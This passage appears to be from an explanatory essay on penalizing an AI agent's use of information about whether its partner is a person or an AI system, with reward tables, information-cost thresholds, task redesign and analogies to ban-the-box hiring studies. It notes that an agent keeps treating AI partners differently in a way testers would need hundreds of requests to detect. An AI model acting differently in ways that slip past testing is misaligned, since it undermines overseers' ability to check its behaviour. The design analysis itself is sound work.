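| 3 | 57% | 8% | 7.64 | 0.145 |
| 5 | 29% | 8% | 7.24 | 0.040 |
| 7 | 7% | 2% | 7.04 | 0.006 |
| 7.66 or more | 0% | 0% | 7.00 | 0 |

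When the penalty for using identity is 7, the agent gives up nearly all the benefit of knowing partner types and almost always confirms before acting. It still acts without confirming three times as often with AI systems as with people, a difference that a tester would need hundreds of requests to detect.

These small amounts of information are useful because the agent can choose what form they take. A signal that is 60% accurate about every partner carries 0.020 nats and adds no reward in this example. With the same amount of information, the agent can gain about 0.13 in reward per request if it stays ignorant about most partners and acts only on an occasional strong clue.

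When the agent has only weak clues, a smaller penalty is enough to make it ignore partner type. With a single signal that is 65% accurate, it can't raise q above 0.65, and it ignores partner type at a penalty of about 4.4. If only 10% of partners are AI systems, the weights in the condition change from one half each to 0.1 and 0.9, and the threshold drops to about 1.3. *Attention elasticities and invariant information costs* (2021) analyzes a similar choice between two actions, in which the decision-maker stops gathering information once one state is likely enough.

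The thresholds also scale with the size of the rewards. If every reward in the example were ten times as large, the designer would have to set the penalty at about 77 per nat. A single penalty for all of an agent's tasks would therefore leave the agent sensitive to type in tasks with large rewards, unless the designer based the penalty on the most valuable task.

### Changing the game instead

Making the agent blind in the confirmation example reduces its average reward from 8.5 to 7, because AI systems now have to wait for confirmations they don't need. The designer could instead change the task so that both types call for the same response. A form that asks people for every necessary detail might do this by raising the reward for acting at once with people from 2 to 8. A blind agent would then average 9, more than the informed agent's original 8.5, and the designer wouldn't need to hide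 identity or penalize its use. The form takes people some effort, which the agent's reward doesn't include.

A partial change also helps. If the form raises the reward for acting at once with people to only 6, the agent will by default act at once with everyone, which earns 8. Knowing its partner's type would still be worth 0.5, because the agent could then confirm with people. But the penalty on information needed to make the agent ignore its partner's type falls from 7.66 to about 1.6 per nat. The fine for short deliveries in the supply example works the same way.

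The researchers who studied hiring made similar recommendations. Agan and Starr suggest pairing ban-the-box laws with measures that change employers' incentives, such as larger tax credits for hiring people with records. Doleac and Hansen, as summarized by Kreuze, favor giving employers more information about applicants with records or helping those applicants prepare better for work.

More information can reduce discrimination if it concerns what matters for the decision. Doleac and Hansen cite Wozniak's finding that black employment rose by 7% to 30% when employers required drug tests. The tests let black applicants who did not use drugs prove it to employers who would otherwise have guessed from race. The completeness score could do the same for a person who writes careful requests.

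A designer who relies on changing the game has to find every task in which people and AI systems call for different responses. A form can make people's requests complete, but people may still negotiate differently from AI systems or overlook different mistakes. An agent that learned to recognize people before the form existed can still use that skill wherever such differences remain.
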